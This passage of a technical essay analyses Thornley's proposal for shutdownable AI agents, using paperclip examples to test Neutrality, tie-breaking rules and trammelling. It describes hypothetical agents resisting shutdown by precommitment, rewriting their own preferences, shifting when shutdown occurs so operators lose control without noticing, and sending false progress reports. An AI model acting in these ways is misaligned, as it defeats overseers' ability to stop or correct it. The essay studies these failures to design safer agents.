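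The agent has to build the robot before the toss. If it waits until after a lucky toss, and resisting shutdown then costs $1, allowing shutdown gives it $1 more at each trajectory length, so it allows shutdown. It can therefore manage the news only by committing itself, or something it controls, to doing what it won't be willing to do later.

Thornley also argues that such commitments use up resources. If the robot costs $1, building it scores about 3.33 (1 + 2.33) and not building it scores 4.5 (2 + 2.5), so the agent doesn't build it.

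But a dollar is a lot in this example. The agent would build the robot for anything less than about 42 cents. If a lucky toss let it earn $300 rather than $3, it would spend up to about $41.67. So to deter the agent, commitments have to use up more than it stands to gain, and the gain grows with the stakes.

If a commitment is cheap enough to be worthwhile, Thornley expects the agent to make it openly. In one version of the case, the agent can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99% chance. Building it openly leaves the agent 50 cents better off at both longer trajectory lengths and no worse off if shutdown is immediate. The agent therefore builds the robot openly, and people almost certainly shut the agent down at once.

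This conclusion follows from Neutrality if secrecy uses extra resources and its only benefit is avoiding shutdown. But an agent that nobody is watching closely could go unnoticed without trying to hide.

Thornley also replies that when the cheapest method is secret, the agent can do even better by arranging to shut down at once unless the news is very good. In the coin case, nearly all the longest lives would then follow a lucky toss and be worth $5. The robot would add almost nothing to their average value, so even a small expense would rule it out. This is a good argument that the agent won't be dangerous, but it also means that the agent has a reason to shut itself down whenever its prospects are ordinary. People would have to make that arrangement expensive too, and the agent might then find the robot attractive again.

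### Matching the length to the plan

The news that an agent manages can even be the result of its own random choice. One forum critic imagines an agent that has learned to pick a trajectory length at random and then plan carefully for that length. If someone standing by the shutdown button sometimes pressed it on a whim, the critic thinks the agent would kill this person to protect its plans.

Neutrality+ can support resisting shutdown. Suppose the agent has a short plan that produces 3 paperclips in a short life and 4 in a long one, and a long plan that produces none in a short life and 10 in a long one. Adding the paperclips from both lengths gives the short plan a score of 7 and the long plan a score of 10. Suppose the agent can also take control of the shutdown button by giving up one paperclip. It could then toss a coin, follow the short plan and stop on heads, and follow the long plan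 and keep going on tails. Short lives would yield 2 paperclips and long lives 9, for a score of 11, which is higher than the long plan's 10.

This only works if the agent sticks to the result of the coin flip. After heads, the long plan would still score higher, because the agent ignores that it is about to stop. An agent that foresaw this and couldn't bind itself would have no reason to take control of the button. But training could produce the habit of sticking to the result, because the training reward for POST encourages the agent both to vary the length and to make the most of whichever length it picks. This case also doesn't require unusual circumstances, since the best way to do most jobs depends on how much time is available.

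### A reason to rewrite its own preferences

The agent favours different things before and after a coin toss because its preferences violate Independence, as they did with the lotteries X, Y and Z. Y offers one paperclip fewer than X in the long life but makes that life more likely. The agent prefers X to Y, yet it prefers a coin toss between Y and Z to a coin toss between X and Z.

Before the toss, the agent wants its later self to choose Y but knows that it will choose X. In this example, the agent would give up as much as 0.47 paperclips at the first timestep to bind itself to choosing Y. It could do so by rewriting its preferences so that it prefers Y to X. It would then resist shutdown whenever resisting leads to Y and allowing shutdown leads to X. Rewriting its preferences could do more harm than the robot, which resists in one situation, because the new preference might affect every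 later decision.

A neutral agent may sometimes use resources to change its preferences about shutdown, even though it doesn't care how long it runs. In the example, it has a reason to do so because the change can improve its average result at one of the trajectory lengths.

Thornley acknowledges the worry and gives much the same replies as for the robot. Rewriting preferences will probably be difficult and take a lot of resources, people can make it harder and more resource-intensive, and the method that takes the fewest resources will probably be easy to notice. An agent that could rewrite its preferences would also gain most by arranging to shut down unless it gets the best news.

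How hard it would be for an agent to change its own future choices depends on how it is built. Retraining a large neural network takes a lot of computing power and is hard to hide. But many agents work from written instructions and notes that they can edit. Such an agent might take only a few seconds to write a note telling itself to choose Y in future, and the note would have the same effect as retraining if the agent reliably followed it.

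### Recklessness

Ignoring the odds of shutdown can also make an agent reckless, even when it doesn't resist. In a case that Thornley calls Work or Steal, an agent can earn $1 for its user legally, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 either way.

| Option | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if shutdown comes late | Expected total |
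|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | $3 |

Stealing yields one more dollar at each length, so a neutral agent always steals, and its user loses $97 on average.

Preventing this without bringing back resistance is hard. The same numbers could apply to an agent that is already about to be shut down and can give up $1 to disable the button. "Work" would then mean disabling the button, and "Steal" would mean leaving it alone. An agent that considers only how much money it makes and when shutdown comes can't choose to work in the first case and leave the button alone in the second. It needs to care about something else, such as whether it breaks the law.

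Thornley proposes adding such concerns by retraining the agent. Because the agent has let people shut it down, they can teach it to care whether it steals. If this lowers the value of the theft in the first timestep from 2 to 0, Work is better at both lengths and the agent works. Developers would need to get POST right on the first attempt, but could then correct the agent's other preferences as often as necessary. This is an advantage, but retraining would not help people the agent had already harmed, and that harm could be much worse than the theft of two dollars.

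The threat of shutdown won't deter a neutral agent, but other setbacks can. Thornley gives the example of a rubbish-collecting robot that is certain to run for four timesteps. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of collecting 4 units of value or being run over and collecting 0. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it is certain to collect 3. It waits, because crossing at once would yield only 2 on average. A fine or confiscation could deter theft in the same way.

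But this also gives the agent a reason to guard against people who interfere with its work. One critic imagines a paperclip agent that sends a killer drone to clear people from the site of a future factory, and hides the drone so that nobody can shoot it down. Hiding the drone helps the agent if people would attack the drone and leave the agent running, but gains it nothing it cares about if they would respond by shutting the agent down. People who object to what a neutral agent is doing should therefore shut it down rather than obstruct it, because it has much less reason to prepare for shutdown than for obstruction.

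## Tie-breaking rules

A tie-breaking rule settles choices that an agent's preferences leave open. It could be as simple as "prefer the longer life". Whether such a rule makes the agent resist shutdown depends on when the agent applies it.

### Before or after the screening

If the paperclip agent first screens its options by Neutrality and Maximality, it applies its rule only to those that remain. The screening removes Resist because it yields one fewer paperclip than Allow at each trajectory length. The agent therefore allows shutdown, even though Resist offers a 90% chance of the longer trajectory that the rule favours.

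If the same rule comes first in the agent's ranking, the agent compares expected lengths before it counts paperclips. Allow gives 1.1 timesteps on average and Resist gives 1.9, so the agent resists. It would resist even if allowing shutdown yielded a million more paperclips at each length.

A milder preference for long lives works like a bonus on a single utility scale, so the agent will sacrifice only a limited amount to resist shutdown. If the bonus is worth one paperclip, an agent that otherwise values lives by how well they went for their length will sacrifice up to 0.8 paperclips to raise its chance of a long life from 0.1 to 0.9.

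A tie-breaking preference for one trajectory length brings back costly shutdown resistance only if it also applies to lotteries in which both lengths are possible. An agent that ranks every long trajectory above every short one, but compares those lotteries by their Neutrality+ scores, still chooses Allow.

Operators can't find out where the tie-breaking rule applies in the agent's decision process by offering it a choice between a guaranteed short life and a guaranteed long one. The screening eliminates neither option, so the agent chooses the long life wherever the rule applies. They need a test like Allow and Resist, where both lengths are possible and a better chance of the long life requires a sacrifice.

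An agent that always takes the longer life prefers it, on the behavioural definition of preference. The agent therefore no longer satisfies POST, and Thornley's derivation of Neutrality from POST no longer covers it. However, that derivation only needs the agent to choose at random between options whose lengths are certain and different. Designers can therefore keep the coin toss for those choices and use another rule when the length is uncertain.

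### Merging the rule into the ranking

A rule could also be added to the ranking below the agent's existing preferences. *Lexicographic Compositions of Multiple Criteria for Decision Making* (Houy and Tadenuma, 2007) shows that this can lead to different choices than applying the rule after the screening. In its example, one criterion prefers x to z, and a second, less important criterion prefers z to y. Screening by the first criterion eliminates z, and the second does not compare x and y, so both remain. If we merge the criteria into one ranking, only x remains, because the merged ranking still ranks z above y.

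Merging can also produce circular preferences if the first criterion is incomplete. Houy and Tadenuma give an example of this from economics, in which we rank divisions of goods first by whether one makes some people better off and nobody worse off than another, and then by whether it leaves anyone envying someone else's share.

Neutrality is incomplete in a similar way, because it doesn't compare options when each is better at a different trajectory length. Suppose the paperclip agent has a third option, Rush, in which it makes the equivalent of one and a half paperclips immediately and nothing later.

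| Option | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of the long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Rush | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If we merge Neutrality with "prefer the longer life", the agent prefers Allow to Resist because Allow yields more paperclips at each length. It also prefers Resist to Rush, and Rush to Allow, because in each case the preferred option makes a long life more likely. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent has no best option. Screening avoids the cycle by removing Resist, but the agent then chooses Rush over Allow. This isn't costly resistance, since Rush does better than Allow in a short life, but the rule still leads the agent to choose a longer expected life.

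Neutrality+ solves both problems if a paperclip counts equally at each length. Allow then scores 4, Rush 3 and Resist 2, so the agent chooses Allow without needing the tie-breaking rule. Houy and Tadenuma prove that merging can't create a circle when the first criterion is complete and transitive and the second has no circles of its own. In that case, merging and screening also lead to the same choice. So it is safer to settle how the agent trades off one length against another before adding a tie-breaking rule.

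### When interfering is free

Tie-breaking rules matter most when the agent can interfere with the shutdown button without giving anything up. In the setting of Thornley's First Theorem, suppose the button is pressed with probability 0.1 if the agent chooses Prevent, 0.5 if it chooses Leave, and 0.9 if it chooses Cause. If an agent with its preference gaps intact chooses each option a third of the time, it interferes with the button two-thirds of the time.

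Someone who only counted button presses wouldn't notice the interference, because the average probability of a press is still 0.5. But if the agent had ten such opportunities, the chance that it left the button alone every time would be 1 in 59,049. Interference also becomes more likely as the agent finds more ways to interfere. With nine free ways to interfere and one way to leave the button alone, an agent that chose among them with equal probability would interfere 90% of the time.

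Some other rules do better than the coin toss, and some do worse. In this table, the agent applies each rule after the screening. The last column assumes that interfering uses up a hundredth of a paperclip at some trajectory length and gains nothing at the others.

| Rule | If interfering is free | If interfering uses up 0.01 paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Prevent, Leave or Cause, a third of the time each | Leave |
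| Prefer the longer life | Prevent | Leave |
| Prefer the shorter life | Cause | Leave |
| Leave things as they are | Leave | Leave |

When Prevent and Cause require even a small sacrifice, all four agents behave the same way, because they eliminate both options before applying the tie-breaking rule. Otherwise, the rule "leave things as they are" is safer than having no rule, while "prefer the longer life" makes an agent that would have interfered occasionally resist shutdown reliably.

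Interfering with the shutdown button is most likely to take nothing away from an agent's task when the agent is idle. For example, an agent waiting for a colleague's reply may have computing time with no other use. Designers can make such moments rarer by giving the agent something useful to do with spare time.

### Coin tosses and the status quo

An advantage of the coin toss is that training for POST already teaches the agent to choose at random between lengths. But Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, shows that an agent which always randomizes between options it can't compare may make a series of choices that leaves it worse off. For example, an agent that tossed a coin over each of the two ice cream swaps would have a one in four chance of trading its mint choc chip for plain mint. Danan also finds that deliberately selecting an option avoids such losses, and that randomizing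 is harmless when the agent is indifferent.

One way to select deliberately is to keep the status quo. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, proposes that people stay with what they have unless they prefer an alternative. The proposal is meant for people who can't put a single probability on an event. Suppose you think the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%, and someone offers you an even $1 bet on either side. Your expected result from betting on rain is between losing 20 cents and gaining 20 cents, and the same is true of betting against it. Under Bewley's rule, you turn down both bets.

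*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that behaves like this. It changes its pizza only if every member agrees, so when the members disagree about whether pepperoni or mushroom is better, it keeps whichever it has.

A committee like this can get stuck with an option that every member likes less than another. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes swapping a mushroom pizza for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They therefore can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this gives such an agent a reason to fill its preference gaps.

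Getting stuck does less harm when the choice is between Prevent, Leave and Cause, because all three yield the same number of paperclips at each trajectory length. The status-quo rule also helps when an agent thinks it can make early shutdown impossible. A coin toss would sometimes lead such an agent to destroy the button, whatever it had to give up to do so, but an agent that treats the working button as the status quo leaves it alone.

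Designers could approximate this rule with a little friction. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a "bid/ask spread" for indifferent traders, who would then need some positive incentive to trade. A shutdown agent could likewise need a gain of at least a hundredth of a paperclip to depart from its current course. This threshold would apply to every kind of change, so nobody would have to list the ways of interfering with the button. The agent would miss only gains below the threshold, which are very small.

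### What counts as the status quo

The safety of the status-quo rule depends on what counts as the status quo. If the status quo is continuing to run, the rule amounts to preferring the longer life, and the agent always chooses Prevent.

Bewley says that for a person who plans a whole lifetime of decisions, rejecting a new option means carrying on with previous plans. This makes the agent's own plans the status quo. An agent that had always planned to disable its shutdown button could do so without breaking the rule, so the rule protects people only if the agent's original plans leave the button alone.

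It is also hard to say which options are new. One version of Bewley's theory counts an option as new only if the decision maker had given it zero probability of appearing. A competent agent would expect some opportunities to interfere with its shutdown button, so few of them would be new in this sense. Another version allows anticipated options to count as new, but it assumes there is a natural way to identify new options. Bewley also concedes that rationality doesn't require people to favour the status quo. We can't expect an agent to adopt the rule just because it is competent, so designers would have to train the agent to follow it.

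Designers could instead define the status quo as what would happen if the agent did nothing to the button. In the example, that gives a press probability of 0.5, so the agent chooses Leave. This works when pressing the button cuts the power, but less well when shutdown is a message the agent has to act on, because an agent that ignores the message keeps working. In that case, the agent needs a separate habit of obeying the message.

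Doing nothing is also the wrong baseline if the shutdown button needs maintenance. Suppose the agent has been changing the battery in a wireless button. If it does nothing, the battery will run out and the button will stop working, so carrying on with previous plans would be a safer baseline. But no tie-breaking rule will help if changing the battery uses up even a little of what the agent cares about and gains it nothing else. Neutrality then makes the agent reject changing the battery, for the same reason that it rejects resisting shutdown when resistance uses up what it cares about. People should therefore maintain the button themselves or make its maintenance part of the agent's task.

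### Least effort and secondary goals

Another possible rule is to pick whichever remaining option takes the least effort. Designers can measure effort in energy or computing steps without mentioning the shutdown button. But they need to be careful about which effort they count. Suppose interfering takes one unit of energy and running for another timestep takes ten.

| Option | Energy used now | Expected energy for the next timestep | Expected total |
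|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Leave | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cause | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that breaks ties by choosing the option that uses less energy chooses Leave if it counts only the energy it uses now. If it counts the expected total, it chooses Cause, because it uses no energy once it is switched off, and the rule then amounts to a preference for shorter trajectories.

Even with the right measure of effort, the easiest option may not be the safest. Making up a reassuring progress report often takes less work than gathering the facts for a true one, and the false report may keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If the agent doesn't otherwise care whether the report is true, a least-effort rule favours the false report.

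A secondary goal can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose the paperclip agent uses staples to break ties, and would make one staple in the next timestep if it were still running. The expected number of staples is 0.9 with Prevent, 0.5 with Leave and 0.1 with Cause, so the agent chooses Prevent. It will interfere whenever doing so loses no paperclips, but not otherwise. To avoid this, the agent has to judge its secondary goal separately at each length too. All three options then yield one staple in the longer life and none in the shorter one, so they remain tied and the agent needs another rule.

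### Leaving the button alone without defining manipulation

The most direct secondary goal would be not to interfere with shutdown, but what counts as interfering depends on what people want. Thornley points out that an agent is resisting if it avoids early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying its user. Thornley also notes that there seems to be no simple formula for telling whether an action manipulates the button, and that simpler conditions are easier to train.

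A tie-breaking rule could instead have the agent choose the remaining option that keeps the probability of a press closest to its baseline. If the baseline is 0.5, Prevent and Cause each shift the probability by 0.4 and Leave keeps it at 0.5, so the agent chooses Leave. The rule requires a forecast of how likely a press is, but not a theory of manipulation.

This rule treats pleasing people and deceiving them alike. Suppose the agent can lay out a report in two ways and has no preference between them. The client would like one better, which would lower the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.4, so the rule picks the other. This harm is limited to ties, so designers can prevent it by making the agent care what the client likes, which would give it a preference between the layouts.

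The baseline is harder to set. If it is the probability of a press when the agent does nothing, it could be very high, because overseers who normally receive reports from the agent might become alarmed and press the button. The rule would then favour options that also alarmed people. A better baseline might be the probability of a press if the agent carried on with its assigned task in a routine way, but designers would have to define "routine" so that it excludes any existing interference.

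A rule like this is still easier to get right than a general aversion to interfering. Thornley worries that a trained aversion may be too narrow or too weak. A rule that applies after the screening can't be too weak, because it never has to outweigh anything the agent wants. It can still be too narrow, but in the cases it misses, the agent may just choose at random. If the rule covered nine in ten free opportunities and the agent chose evenly among Prevent, Leave and Cause in the rest, it would interfere about one time in fifteen, compared with two times in three without the rule.

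## Gaps filled by a history of choices

An agent's preference gaps can fill without anyone adding a rule. If the agent remembers what it has turned down, or sticks to a plan, it may act as if it had preferences between shorter and longer trajectories, even though its values haven't changed. Petersen (2023) named this process trammelling in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

### One pair of lives, two apparent preferences

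Suppose the paperclip agent can get any of three trajectories:

- A: ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩
- A−: ⟨1, 1, shutdown⟩
- B: ⟨1, shutdown⟩

The agent starts with A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A−. It prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them, so neither swap goes against its preferences. But making both swaps leaves it with one paperclip fewer than it started with. Decision theorists call this a single-souring money pump, and the ice cream swaps had the same structure.

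What the agent ends up with depends on how it handles a series of choices. A myopic agent considers each choice by itself. An agent that uses backward induction predicts what it will do at the last choice and works back from there. A resolute agent picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. If each agent tosses a fair coin whenever it has no preference, the chances are as follows:

| Way of choosing | Ends with A | Ends with B | Ends with A− |
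|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Backward induction | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Resolute | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Backward induction, which Steele's *Dynamic Decision Theory* describes as the orthodox approach, doesn't help this agent. The agent foresees that after the first swap it will toss a coin between B and A−. Its first choice is therefore between A, a certain long life, and a gamble that could give either length, and an agent that satisfies POSL has no preference between those. An agent with narrower gaps might prefer A to the gamble and keep A. But Thornley points out that backward induction leads agents with gaps into losses in other money pumps.

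The resolute agent compares all three plans at the start. It rules out A− because A is better, then picks A or B at random. If it picks B, it always refuses the second swap, and so takes ⟨1, shutdown⟩ over ⟨1, 1, shutdown⟩ as if it preferred the shorter trajectory. A copy of the agent with no history would choose between the two at random.

A different history reverses the apparent preference. Suppose the agent starts with ⟨2, shutdown⟩, swaps it for ⟨1, 1, shutdown⟩, and then gets an offer of ⟨1, shutdown⟩. It refuses because it has already given up a better short trajectory, so it acts as if it preferred the longer one. Someone who controlled the order of the offers could therefore make the agent appear to prefer either length.

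In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money-pump arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including Completeness. He also argues that being resolute is not a good way to escape these arguments. Even if he is right about rationality, designers could build a resolute agent.

### An argument that gaps fill themselves

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with preference gaps will tend to fill them. In their example of a pizza committee, John and David each veto one of the two swaps that lead from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni. They could sign a contract to give up their vetoes. But if the second swap came up more often than the first, David would end up with less anchovy, so the contract removes each veto only with a certain probability, chosen to keep the expected amount of anchovy the same. Overall, this turns some mushroom into pepperoni,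 which both John and David want.

An agent could do the same with the length of its life. Suppose that in 100 runs it expects to hold A− and be offered B 20 times, and to hold B and be offered A 40 times. If it accepts only swaps to something it prefers, it refuses all 60. It could instead commit to accepting every swap from A− to B, and toss a coin at the start to decide whether to accept the swaps from B to A. On average, the first kind of swap adds 20 short lives and the second removes 20, so the expected number of short lives stays the same, but 20 long lives improve from A− to A.

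After the coin toss, the agent either ranks A above B and B above A−, or ranks A− last with no preference between A and B. A utility function can represent either pattern. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can make a similar gain whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. If so, only preferences that fit a utility function are stable. For an agent that satisfies POST, any two lives of the same length that it ranks form such a triple with any life of a different length.

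They present this as an intuitive sketch and acknowledge several gaps in it. For example, the committee members consider one swap at a time when trading but look far ahead when signing the contract. The members also need to agree on which offers are likely to come.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that the veto rule causes the loss, not the preference gaps, and proposes a "Caprice Rule" for an agent whose gaps come from having several utility functions. The agent rejects a sequence of swaps if another available sequence is at least as good by all of these functions and better by at least one. It then chooses at random among the remaining sequences. If it holds A− and foresees offers of B and then A, it makes at least the first swap, without first completing its preferences. A myopic agent would miss A, but it wouldn't know this, so it would have no reason to change its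 preferences.

Wentworth replies that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which offers it will get. When someone offers the committee anchovy for its mushroom, it doesn't know whether it can later swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The Caprice Rule works best when the agent knows all its future choices, which is rare outside simple examples.

A designer or a training process could also look ahead on behalf of a myopic agent. Thornley shows that this doesn't always help. Suppose the agent will choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of an improved A, and the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p. If the first case occurs 60% of the time and the second 40%, always choosing B lowers that chance to 0.4. So the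 pressure to fill a gap depends on how uneven the likely offers are, and in practice they will seldom be exactly balanced.

Gossner and Kuzmics, in *Preferences under Ignorance*, give another reason to choose as if one had complete preferences. Their decision maker learns what each option is worth only after making many choices, and can then take an outside option. Its best policy is to choose as if it strictly preferred one option in every pair. This doesn't carry over easily to POST, because the agent's gaps don't come from ignorance about the value of a long life.

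### Deciding when shutdown happens

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (Wentworth, 2023) extends the argument to chance events. An agent could commit in advance to causing shutdown in some cases and preventing it in others, while keeping the overall chance of shutdown the same. In one commenter's example, the agent starts with a 10% chance of an improved life A+, a 40% chance of A− and a 50% chance of B. After the trade, the chance of A+ is 40%, the chance of A− is 10%, and the chance of B is still 50%.

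For example, let A+ be ⟨1, 3, shutdown⟩. On half of all days, the agent can make three paperclips in the second timestep by taking somebody else's wire. On the other days, it can make only one. People shut it down after the first timestep on 80% of the days when it is about to take the wire and on 20% of the other days. These percentages give the agent its original chances. If it can swap them, it gets the new chances.

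The agent now mostly keeps running on days when people want to stop it, and mostly shuts down on days when they would have let it work. The button was meant to let people control when the agent stops, and it no longer does. Operators who only counted shutdowns would not notice the change, because the agent still shuts down early half the time.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent with gaps should accept such a trade. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend a principle that requires it, because the trade only shifts probability from a worse outcome to a better one. A rival principle, Statewise Maximality, allows the agent to refuse. On each day it affects, the trade replaces a long life with a short one or a short life with a long one, so refusing never leaves the agent with an outcome it likes less than the one it would have had by trading.

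If Thornley's agent has a long life, the trade raises its chance of A+ from 20% to 80%. If it has a short life, the trade makes no difference. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to accept the trade when it is free. This is another case of managing the news, but here the overall chance of shutdown doesn't change.

As with the robot built before the coin toss, the agent has to commit to a plan before it knows what kind of day it is, because once it knows, it won't give anything up to prevent a button press. A resolute agent could still carry out the plan. So the resoluteness that protects an agent from money pumps can also make it interfere with shutdown.

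### Petersen's rule and what it guarantees

Petersen wanted to show that an agent can avoid making losing trades without completing its preferences. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, an agent first discards every option that it likes less than another. It then discards any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one.

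Petersen applies this to plans and has the agent remember its earlier options. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable now, unless that plan was worse than another plan available at an earlier choice. At the second choice in the money pump, B and A− are both acceptable, but the agent keeps B because A− was worse than A at the first choice.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a plan worse than another it could have followed. This holds if the agent replans at each step, provided the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A shutdown button may break that assumption, since people are more likely to press it if they foresee bad behaviour. A second proof, for backward induction with Petersen's rule, doesn't need the assumption.

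These proofs show that the agent avoids losing trades. Whether its preference gaps survive is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the agent knows about its future choices:

| The agent's situation | Petersen's conclusion | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its future choices, or assigns probabilities to them | No completion | Conceptual argument |
| Unaware of some future choices, which bring no new options | No completion | Proof, without chance events |
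| Unaware of some future choices, which bring new options | Limited completion | Proof, without chance events |
| Unaware of some future choices, with chance events | None | Left for later work |

Here "no completion" means that the agent can still choose any option that was acceptable at the start. In the money pump, A− was never acceptable, so Petersen doesn't count the agent's reliable refusal of it as completion.

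New options can cause completion even in Petersen's sense. Suppose the agent thinks it is making a final choice between A and B, and picks B. It then discovers it can swap B for A−. It never had a plan about A−, but it now has to refuse, because it could have had A.

For such cases, Petersen uses a version of the rule that also takes into account options from before the discovery. The limit on completion assumes that preferences are transitive and that the options fall into groups, where any two options are comparable if they are in the same group and not comparable otherwise. The best option in each group then always remains open to the agent, so it can choose among at least as many options as there are groups.

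The lives of a POST agent can form such groups, one for each length. The fact-finding example has 36 pairs of one short life and one long life, and Petersen's limit guarantees a gap in only one of them, the pair of the best short life and the best long life. Other pairs may also keep their gaps, depending on what the agent has passed up.

Petersen is optimistic because these best options are the ones we want a gap between. But decisions about shutdown often involve worse lives. An agent that is open-minded between A and B could still reliably choose B over A−, and so appear to prefer shutting down early whenever its prospects are poor.

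Wentworth objects that when the agent knows its future choices, the rule just moves all the trammelling to the start. The agent picks a plan at random, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If the plan includes keeping the shutdown button unpressed, the agent might stop people from pressing it.

Petersen likens the agent to a mule that can't compare hay with water and walks towards one of them at random. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean that it prefers hay to water. If it faced the same choice again, it might choose water. Similarly, an agent that picked B over A+ yesterday might pick A+ today.

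That is a good answer to the claim that the agent's values have become complete, but operators need to be able to stop the agent in the middle of a plan. Petersen agrees that an open choice at the start isn't enough for this and relies on Thornley's other conditions.

Petersen's rule doesn't prevent the trade over shutdown timing either. Every way of completing the agent's preferences ranks A+ above A−, so the trade is an improvement under all of them, and an agent that never passes up such improvements has to accept it. Thornley says much the same of the Caprice Rule, which "already does the shift" from worse outcomes to better ones.

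### Thornley's reply

In a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley gives two reasons to think that trammelling won't bring back resistance. The first is that trammelling can only fill gaps and can't reverse existing preferences. Thornley's agent already prefers Allow to Resist. Even if some history made the agent act as if it preferred ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ to ⟨1, shutdown⟩, it would still prefer Allow to Resist.

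This follows from the definition of a completion, and the ranking by groups of lengths showed that such a completion is possible. It also gives a neutral agent some reason to protect its gaps. If the agent filled them in a way that led it to choose Resist over Allow, it would be choosing something it now disprefers. Thornley has worried that agents have no reason to protect their gaps because filling one never has this result, but here it does. The agent still has no such reason to avoid harmless ways of filling its gaps.

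A resolute agent may even be safer than a myopic one. Suppose an agent satisfies Neutrality but has no settled way to trade off one length against another. It can first switch from Allow to Rush, which yields 1.5 paperclips at each length, and then from Rush to Resist. Neutrality doesn't rule out either switch, because Rush is better than each of the other two options at one length and worse at the other. A myopic agent that tossed a coin at each choice would end up with Resist a quarter of the time. A resolute agent would refuse the second switch because it had already turned down Allow.

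An agent that follows Neutrality+ doesn't need this protection, because it has no gaps between these lotteries for a history to fill.

Thornley's second reason is that trammelling would require a sequence of choices that the agent can't face if it updates its beliefs by conditioning on evidence. To learn to favour ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ over ⟨1, shutdown⟩ this way, the agent would first have to choose between them as certain outcomes, and then between Allow and Resist, where ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ is also possible. The probability of ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ would have to rise from zero, which conditioning doesn't allow.

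However, this is roughly what happens when an agent discovers an option it had never considered. Petersen's theorems about new options cover agents that gave no credence to some continuation and then encountered it. Every real agent will sometimes be in this position, so the second reason is weaker than the first. It also doesn't apply to the trade over when shutdown happens, because that trade is between lotteries in which both lengths are possible throughout.

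### When interference pays for itself

Thornley's reply also applies only where Neutrality rules out resistance. A commenter objects that resistance may take no resources, or may use only resources that don't matter until after the first possible shutdown. For example, an agent working on a long-term plan could divert computing time from the plan to resisting shutdown. If people shut the agent down tomorrow, the quality of the plan will never matter, so the agent loses nothing in the short life.

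The wire example shows the effect of this. The table gives the average number of paperclips at each trajectory length, and a paperclip counts equally at both lengths.

| Option | Short life | Long life | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Trade, using nothing | 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Trade, using 0.5 paperclips in the second timestep | 1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Trade, using 0.5 paperclips in the first timestep | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
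| Trade, using 1 paperclip in the first timestep | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Neutrality requires the trade in the second and third rows, even though the third uses up half a paperclip. Making interference use resources is therefore enough only if the agent would miss those resources at a length where interfering brings no benefit.

The same commenter objects that Thornley's approach lets an agent avoid trammelling but doesn't require it to. This is true of Neutrality in the last two rows, since the trade is worse in the short life and better in the long one. An agent with no further preferences might toss a coin. Neutrality+ does determine whether the agent trades, but it forbids the trade only in the last row. The agent will give up as much as 0.6 paperclips in the first timestep, and this limit rises with the number of paperclips the wire would yield.

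The commenter's third objection is that the gap has to be exact, but training gives approximate results. Suppose a nearly neutral agent gives 99% of the weight to the average of the totals at the two lengths, which ranks options as Neutrality+ does, and 1% to the expected total. This agent still allows shutdown in the original choice between Allow and Resist.

If the second timestep yields N paperclips, Allow is always ahead by one on the first measure, and Resist is ahead by 0.8N − 1 on the second. The agent resists when 0.01 × (0.8N − 1) > 0.99, that is, when N exceeds 125. An agent that departs slightly from Neutrality can therefore pass every low-stakes test and still resist when the stakes are high.

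The commenter also gives a human example, in which you seem to have a gap between two options and face an even chance of each. You would surely give up a dollar in one case to gain a billion dollars in the other. An agent that follows Neutrality+ would make the same trade, just as it invests for a long life at the expense of a short one. The example doesn't refute Neutrality+, because the trade leaves the chance of each option unchanged. But it shows why designers can't expect a small loss at one trajectory length to deter an agent from interfering when it has a lot to gain at another.

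### Would the agent pay to act on an apparent preference?

Thornley leaves open whether a preference that comes from trammelling would have the other features of preference. The resolute agent always chooses B over A− once it has passed up A, but it might or might not also give something up to make B more likely.

Suppose the agent has picked B, but there is a 10% chance that it will get A− anyway. By giving up 0.05 paperclips in the first timestep, it can lower this chance to 1%. A neutral agent refuses, because it would have 0.95 paperclips rather than 1 in a short life and 1.95 rather than 2 in a long one. But if the agent had come to value B over A− by one paperclip, the better odds would be worth 0.09 paperclips to it, so it would give up the 0.05 to make early shutdown more likely.

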